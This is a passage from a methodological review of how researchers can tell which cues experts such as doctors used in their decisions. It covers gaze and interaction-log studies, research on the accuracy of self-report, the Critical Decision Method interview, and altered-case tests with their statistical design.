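Here *v* is how much the person values each option, and *θ* is the share of an option's value that remains while the person looks at the other one. Krajbich and colleagues estimated *θ* at 0.3. Looking left therefore favours the left snack by 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 if both snacks are rated 5, but by only 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 if both are rated 2. The last look should thus predict the choice better when people like both snacks. The model also predicts that people who choose the snack they rated lower will usually have spent more time looking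 at it.

*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) tests these predictions on data from six earlier studies and finds support for neither. In the four datasets that recorded the last look, it predicted choices no better for well-liked pairs than for other pairs, and any significant trend went the other way. People also looked longer at the snack they chose, and the difference was about the same whether or not the choice agreed with their earlier ratings.

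The researchers propose that gaze partly follows the choice. In their account, a person decides, looks at the chosen snack, and presses the key a moment later. A model of this kind, fitted only to choices and response times, still predicted that people would look increasingly at the chosen snack as the key press approached. Most participants looked at the chosen snack even more in the 200 milliseconds after the key press, when looking could no longer affect the choice. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other snack usually disappears after the response in this type of experiment.

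The new model has problems too. When people looked back and forth only two or three times, a longer first look at a snack made them more likely to choose it, which a purely post-decision account cannot explain. The model can also explain why people choose faster between snacks they like only if noise increases with value. But extra noise should make those choices less accurate, and people are more accurate in them. A combination of the two models did not fit all the data either. The researchers conclude that gaze reflects both the decision and its aftermath, which is consistent with the small effects in experiments that control attention.

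The delay between deciding and responding is a fraction of a second in these experiments, but it could be minutes in a hospital. A doctor who has already decided to admit a patient may then spend 45 seconds looking at the medication list to write the admission note. In a log, that time would look like part of the deliberation.

Gaze data may also add little to predictions that already use the details of the case. In *The use of machine learning to understand the role of visual attention* (2024), 30 women decided whether to accept screening for chlamydia in 21 different scenarios. Adding eye movements to the information in each scenario did not improve predictions of the women's choices. With only 630 decisions, the study could have missed a small improvement, and the researchers call for tests on other datasets.

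### Can a log show what people took in?

People must take in a cue they have read before they can use it, and researchers can test directly whether they have. *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 62 lay people aged 18 to 30, mostly experienced users of language models in China. Each used a language model to help write an announcement for a club trip or a lecture, or an advertisement for a roommate. The screen showed a chat window on one side and an editable draft on the other. The software logged pointer movements, clicks, scrolling, copying and edits, along with what was on the screen at each moment.

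After a participant submitted the text, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 split it into single statements and wrote a question with four possible answers about each, up to 20 per person. Participants answered 881 of the 1,187 questions correctly, or 74%. If they guessed at random whenever they did not know, they knew the answers to about 66% of the questions. They could have known some answers without reading the draft, because the instructions gave facts such as the time of the lecture.

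A statement may appear in the chat, then in the draft, and later in different words further down the page. TraceMind, the system Mei and colleagues built, finds each version and works out where it was on the screen. It then combines three predictions of whether the participant will recognise the statement: one from a map of pointer movements around the text, one from a timeline of actions, and one from 40 measures of behaviour, such as returns to the statement. Mei and colleagues tested the system only on participants whose data they had left out of training.

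TraceMind has a reported AUROC of 81%, which means it scores a randomly chosen recognised statement higher than a randomly chosen unrecognised one about 81% of the time. Chance would be 50%.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TraceMind | 81.2% |
| Best alternative, with the same inputs | 76.7% |
| Wording, length, position and origin of the statement, without behaviour | 65.0% |
| Ordinary totals, such as time on screen, pointer dwell, clicks and edits | 62.3% |

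The ordinary totals, which a researcher would get from most logs, predicted recognition slightly less well than a model that ignored behaviour. Pointer movements directly over a statement were almost useless on their own, with an AUROC of 53%. Adding movements near the statement raised the AUROC to 78%.

Participants were more likely to recognise statements that they had returned to, clicked near or edited. Time on screen was also associated with recognition, but the evidence was weaker. Among statements that came from the chat, participants recognised 68% of those they never edited, 76% of those they edited once and 79% of those they edited repeatedly. Recognition was almost the same whether a statement had entered the draft word for word or in a new form. These are correlations, and participants may have edited statements because they already cared about them.

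The log also contained some information about mistakes that participants did not notice. They gave 102 wrong answers with high confidence, a third of all their errors. On these answers, they had checked the source less often before editing than on confident correct ones (0.57 times on average against 0.99) and were less likely to have returned to the statement in the draft (43% against 57%). Five of the 40 measures differed significantly, all in the direction of weaker engagement, but chance alone would produce about two significant differences.

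Even recognising information does not show that someone used it. A doctor may recognise a patient's potassium level a minute after reading it but have given it no weight, or may have based the decision on it and then forgotten the figure. Participants in Mei and colleagues' study did not have to make any decision that depended on the statements, so the results cannot show which ones they would have used. Mei and colleagues present their measure as one of immediate recognition rather than comprehension or application, and note that nobody independently checked the machine-written questions.

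### Reconstructing analysts' reasoning

In *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions*, Dou, Jeong and colleagues (2009) tested how much of experts' reasoning other people could reconstruct from a log of their actions. Ten financial analysts, averaging 9.9 years' experience, spent 20 minutes looking for fraud in 300 invented bank transfers while thinking aloud. The software recorded actions such as highlighting a keyword or opening an account. Four students with no training in fraud detection then studied visual displays of the logs and wrote down what they thought each analyst had done. The researchers compared these notes with transcripts of the analysts' actions and comments.

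On average, the students recovered 79% of the analysts' findings, 60% of their strategies and 60% of their methods. A strategy might be to look for suspicious combinations of keywords, such as Mexico and pharmaceuticals, and a method is the steps for carrying it out. The figure for findings is less impressive than it looks, because a student only had to notice that the analyst had reached a decision, not what it was, and the log contained clues in the form of gaps where analysts stopped to write their findings on paper. Strategies and methods were graded more strictly. Giving half a point for partly right answers raises their figures to 71% and 73%.

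The students did much worse on the methods of two analysts who had worked from spikes in a chart. The log recorded actions in the software but not the pattern the analysts saw, so the students could not tell what had prompted those actions. The transcripts also rely on the analysts' own accounts of their reasoning, so a match means a log can reproduce part of what experts say they did, but does not establish that their decisions depended on it.

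### What a log can rule out

A log is most useful for showing what an expert did not use. If a doctor never learned a cue's value, the decision would have been the same whatever that value was. In Harries's study, the doctors had to open a cue to see it, and the patients were fictional, so the doctors could not have learned its value elsewhere. When a doctor opened six of the 13 cues, the number of possible sets of used cues fell from 8,192 (2¹³) to 64 (2⁶).

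In a hospital, researchers have to check whether a doctor had another source before concluding from a log that the doctor did not use a piece of information. A doctor who never opened the ambulance record may still have used the ambulance as a cue after seeing the crew bring the patient in. The conclusion also holds only for the case in question. A doctor who has already found a reason not to prescribe does not need to look up the patient's attitude to treatment, but the same cue may determine the decision in the next case.

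The log is much weaker evidence of how much weight the doctor gave each of the six cues they opened. Over many similar cases, researchers can rank cues roughly by how often the doctor opens them. But Harries's correlation of 0.59 came from 100 judgments of the same kind, made with software that showed only what the doctor asked for. The log of a single admission usually has only one or two openings per cue, and its dwell times also depend on the screen layout and on when the doctor made the decision.

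## Can experts say what they used?

The simplest way to find out how much weight a doctor gave each cue is to ask the doctor. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people can answer such questions.

### Two views of self-report

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people usually cannot observe what caused their judgments, and infer a plausible cause instead. In one experiment, passers-by in a shop who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. On this view, a doctor who says that the heart tracing was decisive may be relying on a general belief that heart tracings are decisive in such cases. The doctor's explanation will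 be right whenever that belief fits the case, but a colleague with the same belief could have given it too.

*People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) describes another kind of experiment, in which people choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. On some trials the researchers present the rejected face as the chosen one, and participants give reasons for preferring it. Those reasons cannot have caused their choice, because they chose the other face. Such experiments show that people can give reasons unconnected with their decision, but not how often they do. The stockings experiment is also an unusually hard test, because each shopper chose only once and the effect of position is visible only across many shoppers.

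Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980, and again in *Protocol Analysis* (1984), that the value of a report depends on when and how researchers ask for it. People who think aloud during a task say what is in their short-term memory and do not need to infer anything, whereas people who explain a decision later have forgotten part of it and fill the gaps with guesses. Ericsson and Simon argued that thinking aloud may slow people down but does not change how they think, as long as the instructions do not draw attention to things they would otherwise ignore.

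They also say that when a person recognises something at once, or has practised a step until it is automatic, no intermediate thoughts pass through memory for the person to report. This matters for experts, who do much of their work by recognition. A cardiologist may recognise a heart attack in a tracing at a glance but be unable to say which feature showed it. Harries also cites an experiment by Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks in which thinking aloud made people worse at puzzles that depend on a sudden insight.

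People can have a cue in mind without using it. Ericsson and Simon's reply therefore supports people's reports of what they are considering more than their reports of how much each cue affected their decision, which are the reports Nisbett and Wilson doubted.

### Lay people choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested reports of weights directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies included 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed someone else's. The participants were lay people recruited online, and the choices expressed preferences, so none was right or wrong.

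Each of the 723 participants made 100 choices between two options described by nine cues. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with cues such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards participants rated how much they had cared about each cue on a 100-point scale, and said which cues they had cared about at all.

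The researchers then estimated each person's weights from the choices. In the basic model, the value *V* of an option is a weighted sum of its cues, as in policy capturing, and the probability of choosing A over B is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

Here *β* measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. The researchers also fitted models of three shortcuts. A person may decide by a single cue, give equal weight to every cue they consider, or note only which option is better on each cue, not by how much. Combining these gives six possible methods, including the full weighted sum.

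Morris and colleagues found that the full weighted sum, which earlier studies had assumed everyone uses, best described only 40% of their participants. Assuming the wrong strategy can make an accurate report look inaccurate. Suppose someone compares two homes on size, kitchen and traffic and chooses the one that wins on more of them. A model that gives large differences more influence than small ones may assign unequal weights to the three cues, and the person's truthful answer that all three counted equally will then look wrong.

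With each person's method taken into account, stated and fitted weights agreed well on average:

| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation, stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one cue | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Same, each person's three heaviest cues only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
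| Identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single cue, and they could get a correlation near 1 by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. People were worse at describing their method, but did better than the 17% expected from guessing.

An accurate report could still be an inference of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of the 421 observers all the choices one earlier participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The original participants received no such bonus but were more accurate. Their mean correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so the observers' correlations were about 0.63 and 0.32. An outsider can therefore infer a good deal from the choices alone, especially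 about homes, but people also know something about their own choices that an outsider does not.

Participants could have that extra knowledge without observing their own thinking. For example, they might remember what they disliked about a previous flat. However, people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race. Morris and colleagues concede that these results do not rule out this explanation.

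They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists underestimated how well people know their own weights. Their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave. On average, they predicted that 36% of people would identify their own method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

Several features of the studies made accurate reports easier. The options came in tables with every cue labelled, and the researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. They also excluded about a fifth of their recruits, for reasons such as inattention or failing questions about the instructions. Finally, the choices had no right answer, so a person could adopt a rule such as "take the bigger home", follow it 100 times and then report it.

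### What doctors say and what their judgments show

Studies of doctors have mostly been less encouraging. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) report on the earlier session of Harries's study, in which family doctors around Plymouth judged 130 fictional patients with all 13 cues visible. Afterwards the doctors said which way each cue had moved them and rated its bearing on their decisions from 0 to 10.

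| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34 doctors) | Had a significant fitted weight in that direction (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |

The table somewhat exaggerates the gap. With 130 cases, a standardised weight below about 0.14 would usually not be significant, so some doctors may have used family history a little. But a doctor who rates a cue at 8 out of 10 is claiming to have used it more than a little. Doctors who misjudged their use of a cue mostly overstated it. The fitted weight was usually close to zero for cues they said they had not used, but it could be large or negligible for cues they said they had used heavily.

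Harries reports an average correlation of 0.66 between stated and fitted weights for all 33 doctors, and 0.69 when they judged whether to prescribe drugs to prevent migraine. Both figures are below those for homes but above the 0.57 for films, so the contrast between accurate lay people and inaccurate experts is less clear than the two sets of conclusions suggest.

Doctors may know what they do but be unable to put it into numbers. The first study in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* tested whether 32 family doctors could recognise their own policies. Harries's thesis gives the details of what appears to be the same study. About ten months after making their judgments, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of cue weights, their own and 11 other doctors', and picked the three most likely to be theirs. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For cholesterol drugs, 57%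 of the doctors had the chart of their fitted weights among their three picks. In a separate set of charts, 60% picked the one showing their own earlier ratings. For migraine, both figures were 40%.

The doctors recognised their fitted weights more often than chance would predict, but those who did so had not given significantly more accurate ratings than those who did not. Harries rejected the idea that doctors have good insight but lack the means to express it. However, the test was hard, because doctors who often fail to recognise their own ratings after ten months may also fail to recognise a policy they knew well at the time. A doctor could also pick the right chart because it looks like good practice, without recognising it as their own.

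Other evidence suggests that doctors' reports partly describe good practice rather than what they did. Beckstead, Pezzo and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' tacit and stated policies for determining patient benefit*, had 36 Canadian physicians judge how much 32 fictional heart patients would benefit from cardiac rehabilitation, a programme of recovery after heart treatment. The descriptions gave each patient's sex, age, type of procedure, muscle or joint pain, and motivation. The physicians agreed more in how they described their judgments than in how they made them, as one would expect if they drew their descriptions from shared ideas about what should count. Random error may explain some of the difference, because the weight each physician gave to each factor was estimated from only 32 judgments, and errors in these estimates make the physicians' judgments look less alike.

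Overall, the physicians judged women less likely than men to benefit, and about one in three seemed unaware of their bias. A biased physician who reported giving sex no weight may have been unaware of the bias or unwilling to admit it. Either way, a model builder who relied on these reports would leave out a cue that had affected the judgments.

### What doctors say while deciding

Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, used the method that Ericsson and Simon recommended. Twenty family doctors in Stockholm thought aloud about six patients, whose details appeared over six successive screens, and then decided whether to prescribe a drug. If a doctor was silent for 10 to 15 seconds, the researcher reminded them to keep talking. The researchers coded each statement for the cue it mentioned and for whether it favoured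 the drug. Two coders agreed more than 90% of the time on the first six doctors' statements.

The most useful finding is that doctors could use the same fact to argue for or against treatment. They made 21 statements citing one patient's smoking in favour of the drug and 10 citing it against. Some thought smoking strengthened the case for treatment because it raised the risk of heart disease, while others wanted to deal with the smoking first. Another patient had angina and was overweight. One doctor gave both facts as reasons to treat him, and another wanted him to lose weight first. A list of only the cues that mattered would make these doctors appear to agree.

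The statements were less informative about the decisions themselves. The balance of favourable and unfavourable statements differed significantly in only two of the six cases between doctors who prescribed and those who refused. With 20 doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The most common type of statement repeated information from the screen. Swedish guidelines called for a numerical estimate of risk in four of the cases, but only two doctors mentioned one. The others may not have made an estimate, or may have made a rough one without saying so.

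At regular intervals during each case, ten of the doctors also rated their willingness to prescribe. In a 2003 paper on the same sessions, Backlund and colleagues compared these ratings with the spoken statements and found that both showed preferences developing in similar ways. Making the ratings did not change the doctors' decisions. The agreement does not show that either the ratings or the statements are correct, but a jump in the ratings from one screen to the next can be traced to the information that was added. If a doctor's willingness rises from 30 to 70 when a new screen shows that the patient has diabetes, that is closer to evidence that the doctor used the information than a remark about diabetes would be. The size of the jump may still depend on what the doctor already knew.

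### Why do the results differ?

The task clearly matters, because Morris and colleagues used the same questions and the same kind of participants for homes and films, yet the average correlation fell from above 0.80 for homes to 0.57 for films. Part of the fall may be statistical, since films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too, and correlated cues make fitted weights less precise.

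Expertise could make reports worse, because practice makes some steps automatic and training supplies plausible reasons. In Harries's data, doctors were much more prone to overrate some cues than others, but no doctor was significantly more prone to overrating than the rest. This suggests shared beliefs about particular cues, such as family history, rather than a general lack of self-knowledge in some doctors. But lay people make the same kind of mistake. In a study by Summers and colleagues, described by Harries, 131 students judged nations on four cues. According to the fitted models, 26% of the students used all four, but 98% said they had. None of these studies gave experts and lay people the same task, so the effect of expertise is unknown.

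The statistical model explains less of the difference than Morris and colleagues' criticism might suggest. Ordinary regression can already represent a doctor who uses one cue or weighs several equally. The doctors judged one patient at a time, so they could not use the shortcut of registering only which of two options is better. Regression would miss interactions, such as a doctor considering age only in women. Harries looked for interactions in another 36 doctors, using patterns that some of them had described. More complex models fitted 21 doctors' prescribing better, but the match between ratings and weights did not differ significantly between these doctors and the other 15. Overrating therefore does not seem to come mainly from the simple model, though she could not test every possible pattern.

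The wording of the question is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a doctor asked about a cue's "bearing" on a decision might rate its medical importance instead. To check this, Harries had the 36 doctors judge patients' risk of heart disease as well as whether to prescribe. A cue's medical importance should match its influence on a risk judgment, but the doctors still overrated some cues. They may instead have been reporting what they had attended to, since doctors' ratings resembled the cues they inspected more than the cues they used.

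When researchers ask people for their weights also matters. In a study by Reilly and Doherty that Harries reviews, 40 students judged job offers described by 19 cues. The correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.20 when the students gave their ratings before the task and 0.44 when they gave them afterwards. The students were lay people judging something close to a preference, as in Morris and colleagues' studies, and they did worse than the doctors. The mixed results therefore most likely reflect a combination of the number of cues, the simplicity of the rule people follow and the way researchers ask, and expertise may also contribute.

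### Asking for a usable report

To learn what an expert is considering, a researcher should ask the expert to think aloud during the task, and should say only "please keep talking" if the expert falls silent. Asking "why?" during the task prompts an explanation and may change the decision. The researcher should ask about weights immediately after a set of similar cases, while the expert's decisions are recent, although knowing the decision can distort the expert's answer.

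The researcher should then ask how the expert decided before asking for any numbers. The doctor with the chest-pain patients might say that a high blood test was enough for admission by itself, or that several weaker signs had to add up. A doctor who follows the first rule cannot sensibly divide 100 points among forty cues. For each cue the doctor names, the researcher can follow up by asking which values counted for admission, which counted against it, and whether this was true for every patient. The researcher should ask separately what the doctor thinks *should* matter, to keep textbook knowledge out of the other answers.

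It also helps to ask experts which of the cues they inspected made no difference. In the Plymouth study, experts were more reliable when they said a cue made no difference than when they said they had used it heavily. But such denials are not safe to rely on for sensitive cues such as sex or race, since the physicians with a bias were unaware of it.

The researcher needs to check each expert's report against that person's own judgments, because averages hide large differences between people. Morris and colleagues' participants ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance, and their questionnaire ratings of how introspective they were did not predict their accuracy. A few dozen cases in which the cues vary independently can reveal gross errors, such as an expert calling a cue decisive when it has no detectable effect. The researcher can also ask a colleague to guess the expert's weights from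 the same decisions. If the colleague's guesses are as accurate as the expert's report, the report adds no information beyond what was already in the decisions.

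## What do counterfactual questions show?

Instead of asking a doctor to weigh forty cues, a researcher can ask about one change to one case. Would the doctor have admitted this patient if the blood test had been normal? This question matches the definition of used information. Let *d*(*x*) be the expert's decision on a case *x*, and let *x*′ be the same case with one cue changed and everything else kept. The expert used that cue if:

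*d*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*′)

The answer to a counterfactual question depends on the cue's new value as well as on which cue is changed. If a blood test result was ten times the normal limit, lowering it to nine times might not change the doctor's decision, while lowering it to normal might lead the doctor to send the patient home. A researcher who tried only the smaller change would wrongly conclude that the doctor ignored the test. Deleting the result is different from changing it, because the doctor might order a new test or assume that a colleague had thought one unnecessary.

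Researchers use "counterfactual" for two different procedures. They can ask experts what they would have decided if the case had been different, which produces a prediction, or they can give experts the altered case and record what they decide. Only the prediction depends on how well experts know their own decision-making. But researchers cannot rerun a fire or an emergency admission with one cue changed, so for real events prediction is often the only option.

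### The Critical Decision Method

The best-known method for interviewing people about real decisions is the Critical Decision Method. Gary Klein developed it with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in a project on fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to his *Critical Decision Method*. Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain the theory behind it in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. Experts in the field rarely report comparing options. They recognise a situation as typical, think of the usual response, and carry it out unless they see a problem with it. Interviewers therefore ask about unusual incidents in which a less experienced person might have failed.

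Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the interview into four passes over the same incident. First, the expert chooses an incident in which they made the decisions and recounts it from start to finish while the interviewer mostly listens. Second, the interviewer retells the story, the expert corrects it, and together they draw a timeline that marks the turning points. Third, the interviewer asks about cues, goals, options and doubts at each turning point. Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions.

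Klein and MacGregor's guide for interviews with commanders at wildland fires includes these questions:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Cues | "What information relevant to the decision was available and how was it obtained?" |
| Confidence | "How confident was the officer in the information?" |
| Alternatives | "What other options were considered?" |
| Reasons | "How was this option selected?" |
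| Experience | "How might a less experienced officer have behaved differently?" |

One of their accounts of city fires concerns an overturned tanker truck burning on a motorway ramp. The fire chief drove towards a column of black smoke instead of the address the dispatcher had given. He was relieved to see that the tank had split lengthwise, because a tank broken in half would have been more likely to explode. The injured driver told him that the load was jet fuel, and the chief called for a unit that sprayed foam. Later, when he thought the fire was nearly under control, a storm sewer exploded behind him and he called for another alarm.

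The sewer is the best-supported cue in the story because the chief's assessment changed just after the explosion, much as a doctor's willingness to prescribe might jump when a new screen appears. The driver's answer is harder to judge because the chief could already see burning fuel and might have called for foam whatever the driver said.

### What the "what if" questions vary

An interviewer could settle the point about the driver, as far as the chief's self-knowledge allows, by asking the chief whether he would have called for foam without knowing the load. Standard "what if" questions rarely change a cue in this way. Klein and MacGregor found it useful to ask wildland commanders what might have happened if they had not taken an action, which brought out the expectations behind it. In a study of intensive-care referrals that Brown and colleagues describe, interviewers asked senior doctors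 what a novice would have done, what they themselves would do with hindsight, and what advice they would give. These questions change the action, the person or the state of knowledge, but not the cues. They can produce good training material, but to learn what a decision depended on, a researcher must also ask questions that change one cue at a time.

The questions about cues can also combine different kinds of information. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes the question "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" in its template for a shortened interview. A doctor could truthfully name a test that the decision required but nobody had done, or one whose result the doctor had read and any good doctor would consider. As with questions about weights, the researcher should ask about each separately.

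### How far can the interview be trusted?

Klein and MacGregor concede that the critical cues were particularly hard to obtain for decisions made by recognition, because experts are less conscious of those cues. Experts could name cues more easily when they had time to deliberate. This is a serious limitation, since the interview was designed for decisions made by recognition. The researchers also had to infer much of their analysis of each decision from the expert's account, so two analysts might reach different results from the same interview.

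Memory is another problem. Klein and MacGregor usually looked for incidents from the previous three months, but the tanker fire had happened 18 months earlier. Brown and colleagues, citing a 1998 examination of the method by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, acknowledge that experts may also invent reasons that make their decisions look better founded. They reply that retelling the incident helps experts remember it accurately, and that the interview is not meant to recover exactly what happened. The retelling lets the expert correct the interviewer's mistakes, but nobody checks the expert's own account for mistakes. And a researcher who wants to know which cues a decision depended on needs to recover part of what happened. Klein and MacGregor report that experts were almost always pleased with the accuracy of the finished accounts. This is evidence that the interviewers listened well, but not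 that the experts were right about their own reasons.

The interview has a stronger record of finding cues that researchers would not have thought of. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* summarises a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of 22 neonatal intensive care nurses with an average of 13 years' experience. These nurses could detect potentially life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests confirmed them. The researchers identified a range of cues that helped the nurses, including some that were not in the nursing literature of the time. The nurses cannot have taken those cues from a textbook, so the finding counts against the view that experts' explanations merely repeat what they were taught. However, the nurses could still have learned the cues from colleagues without using them, and the interviews alone could not show whether a nurse would have decided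 differently about an infant if the cue had been absent.

The choice of experts matters too. Miletello (1995) later used the same interview method in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, recruiting 14 highly experienced neonatal nurses and five less experienced ones from three hospitals. The experienced nurses had at least five years in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. A comparison group helps separate cues that come with experience from those every nurse knows, though five nurses are very few. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service do not always match performance, and a manager's nomination may not either.

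Sometimes an expert states a rule precisely enough to test. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected that pilots would be unable to take off until after lunch. A researcher could test whether her forecasts depend on this rule by showing her the same morning's weather data with photographs in which eight, ten or twelve floors are visible.

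### Giving the expert an altered case

An altered-case test works best when the expert normally decides from a file or an image that a researcher can copy. For the doctor with the chest-pain patients, the researcher would collect the doctor's decisions on a set of written cases, then make an altered version of each case, with the blood test changed from high to normal, and a repeat with no cue changed. After a delay, the researcher would present the altered cases and repeats in random order, mixed with new cases, without telling the doctor which is which.

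The doctor must not recognise the cases, because a doctor who remembers a patient may repeat the earlier decision to appear consistent, which would hide the effect of the blood test. Changing names and other incidental details helps, but the researcher must disguise the repeated and altered cases in the same way, since different disguises could themselves lead to different decisions.

The delay should be long enough for the doctor to forget the patients but short enough that the doctor's practice stays the same. Ten months may be too long, since some doctors in Harries's study seemed to have changed how they weighed the cues. The delay should be the same for repeated and altered cases, so that any general change in practice affects both.

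### Separating use from inconsistency

Doctors do not always make the same decision when they see the same case again. Suppose a doctor's decision differs from the original in 10% of cases repeated unchanged and 18% of cases repeated with a different blood test result. The net effect of changing the result is then 8 percentage points. Without the unchanged repeats, a researcher would have reported an effect of 18 points, more than half of which is inconsistency.

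The net effect is still not quite the share of cases in which the blood test mattered, because inconsistency can also cancel a real change. Let *r* be the rate of changed decisions on repeats and *a* the rate on altered cases. If the doctor is equally inconsistent on every case, the share *u* in which the doctor's usual decision depends on the blood test is:

*u* = (*a* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

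Doctors are probably less consistent on borderline cases, so this correction is only approximate. The result also depends on which cases are in the set. A patient with six alarming signs will be admitted whether or not the blood test is high, so a set full of such patients would make the test look unimportant.

The researcher also needs enough cases to distinguish 18% from 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of cases of each kind is:

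*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*(1 − *r*) + *a*(1 − *a*)] / (*a* − *r*)² ≈ 291

For one cue, the doctor would therefore have to make about 870 decisions, including the originals, which would take 29 hours at two minutes each. An analysis that pairs the repeat and the altered version of each case may need somewhat fewer decisions.

With only 50 cases of each kind, the doctor would change, on average, five decisions on repeats and nine on altered cases. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect would run from about −6 to 22 points, so the result would be compatible with no effect or a large one. With the same 10% inconsistency on repeats, about 17 cases of each kind would be enough to detect a cue that changes half the decisions.

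Researchers can ask each doctor to judge fewer cases by pooling decisions from many doctors. Thirty doctors who each judged ten cases of each kind would provide 300 decisions of each kind, though the study might need more because decisions by the same doctor are not fully independent. The average could also hide the fact that one doctor in ten always uses the blood test and the rest never do. Researchers can also ask doctors to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they favour admission, which can reveal a change too small to reverse the decision. But a fall from 90 to 80 would show only that the blood test affected the doctor's confidence, not that the decision depended on it.

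### Cues that work together or replace each other

Changing one cue at a time can miss cues that the expert uses in combination. The table compares two invented doctors who consider only the blood test and the heart tracing. One admits patients only if both are abnormal, and the other admits them if either is.

| Blood test | Heart tracing | Doctor who requires both | Doctor who requires either |
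|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Admit | Admit |
| Normal | Abnormal | Send home | Admit |
| Abnormal | Normal | Send home | Admit |
| Normal | Normal | Send home | Send home |

Suppose both of a patient's results are abnormal. If the researcher makes either one normal, the doctor who requires both changes the decision, so the test correctly identifies both cues. The doctor who requires either still admits the patient, so the strict definition wrongly implies that this doctor used neither cue. The researcher must make both results normal to see that the decision depended on the pair. For a patient with two normal results, the test instead fails for the doctor who requires both. Making one result abnormal doesn't change that doctor's decision, even though the doctor always considers both.

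The remedy is to change cues in pairs as well as singly, and to start from different kinds of patient. A patient with 40 cues allows 40 single changes and 780 paired changes, even if each cue has only one alternative value. If a reliable log shows that the doctor opened only nine of the cues and had no other source for the rest, only nine single changes and 36 pairs remain. Interviews can shorten the list further, because a doctor who says "either result would have been enough" has told the researcher which pair to try. Testing pairs can still miss the effect of larger combinations. If a doctor admits patients with any three of six warning signs, removing any two signs from a patient who has all six won't change the decision.

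### Impossible cases and suspicious experts

Some changes to a case produce a patient who could not exist. If a researcher changes the blood test to normal but leaves a note saying "blood test confirms heart damage", the doctor may assume a clerical error and admit the patient anyway. The blood test will then appear unused, although the doctor would have relied on a normal result that fitted the rest of the file. So the researcher has to change every mention of the result. But if the file also contains a later scan showing the same damage, changing the scan to match would alter a second cue, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the blood test.

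The researcher can ask another doctor, who doesn't know the purpose of the altered files, to read them and mark any that seem implausible. The researcher can also choose changes that produce combinations found in real patients, such as the rare high laboratory value without an ambulance in the constructed example. If the two cues always occur together in practice, an altered case may still show how the doctor being studied would respond, but that doctor has no experience of such patients and may be improvising.

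Experts can also guess what the researcher is testing. A doctor who sees two nearly identical patients, one male and one female, is likely to suspect a study of sex bias and to treat them alike. A long delay and many unrelated cases between the two make this less likely. For sensitive cues, it is safer to randomly assign each doctor to see only one version of a case and then compare the groups. No doctor can then compare the versions directly, but the study shows only the average effect across doctors. Afterwards, the researcher should ask the doctors what they thought the study was about and whether they recognised any patients.

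### Comparing predictions with decisions

The two procedures can be checked against each other. The Plymouth study of family doctors comes close to such a check, because each fitted weight approximates the average effect of changing a cue. Doctors who said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe far outnumbered those with a detectable weight for it. But the doctors were describing a general tendency rather than predicting their decision about a particular patient.

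To compare a doctor's predictions directly with their decisions, the researcher would ask the doctor to predict the effect of each change and to decide the altered cases. The decisions should come first, because a doctor who has just predicted that a normal blood test would change the decision may try to match that prediction. The researcher must then ask for the predictions without reminding the doctor of the decisions on the altered cases.

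Simple accuracy would be a misleading score. In the invented study, decisions changed in 18% of altered cases, so a doctor who always predicted "no change" would be right 82% of the time. If the doctor is equally inconsistent on every case, even perfect knowledge of his or her usual decisions would give only about 90%, because inconsistency would make one prediction in ten wrong. Comparing how often decisions changed when the doctor predicted a change and when the doctor predicted none is more informative. With perfect self-knowledge, those rates would be about 90% and 10%. If both were 18%, the predictions would contain no information about which decisions depended on the blood test.

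## What does feedback after a decision add, and how does the decision distort it?

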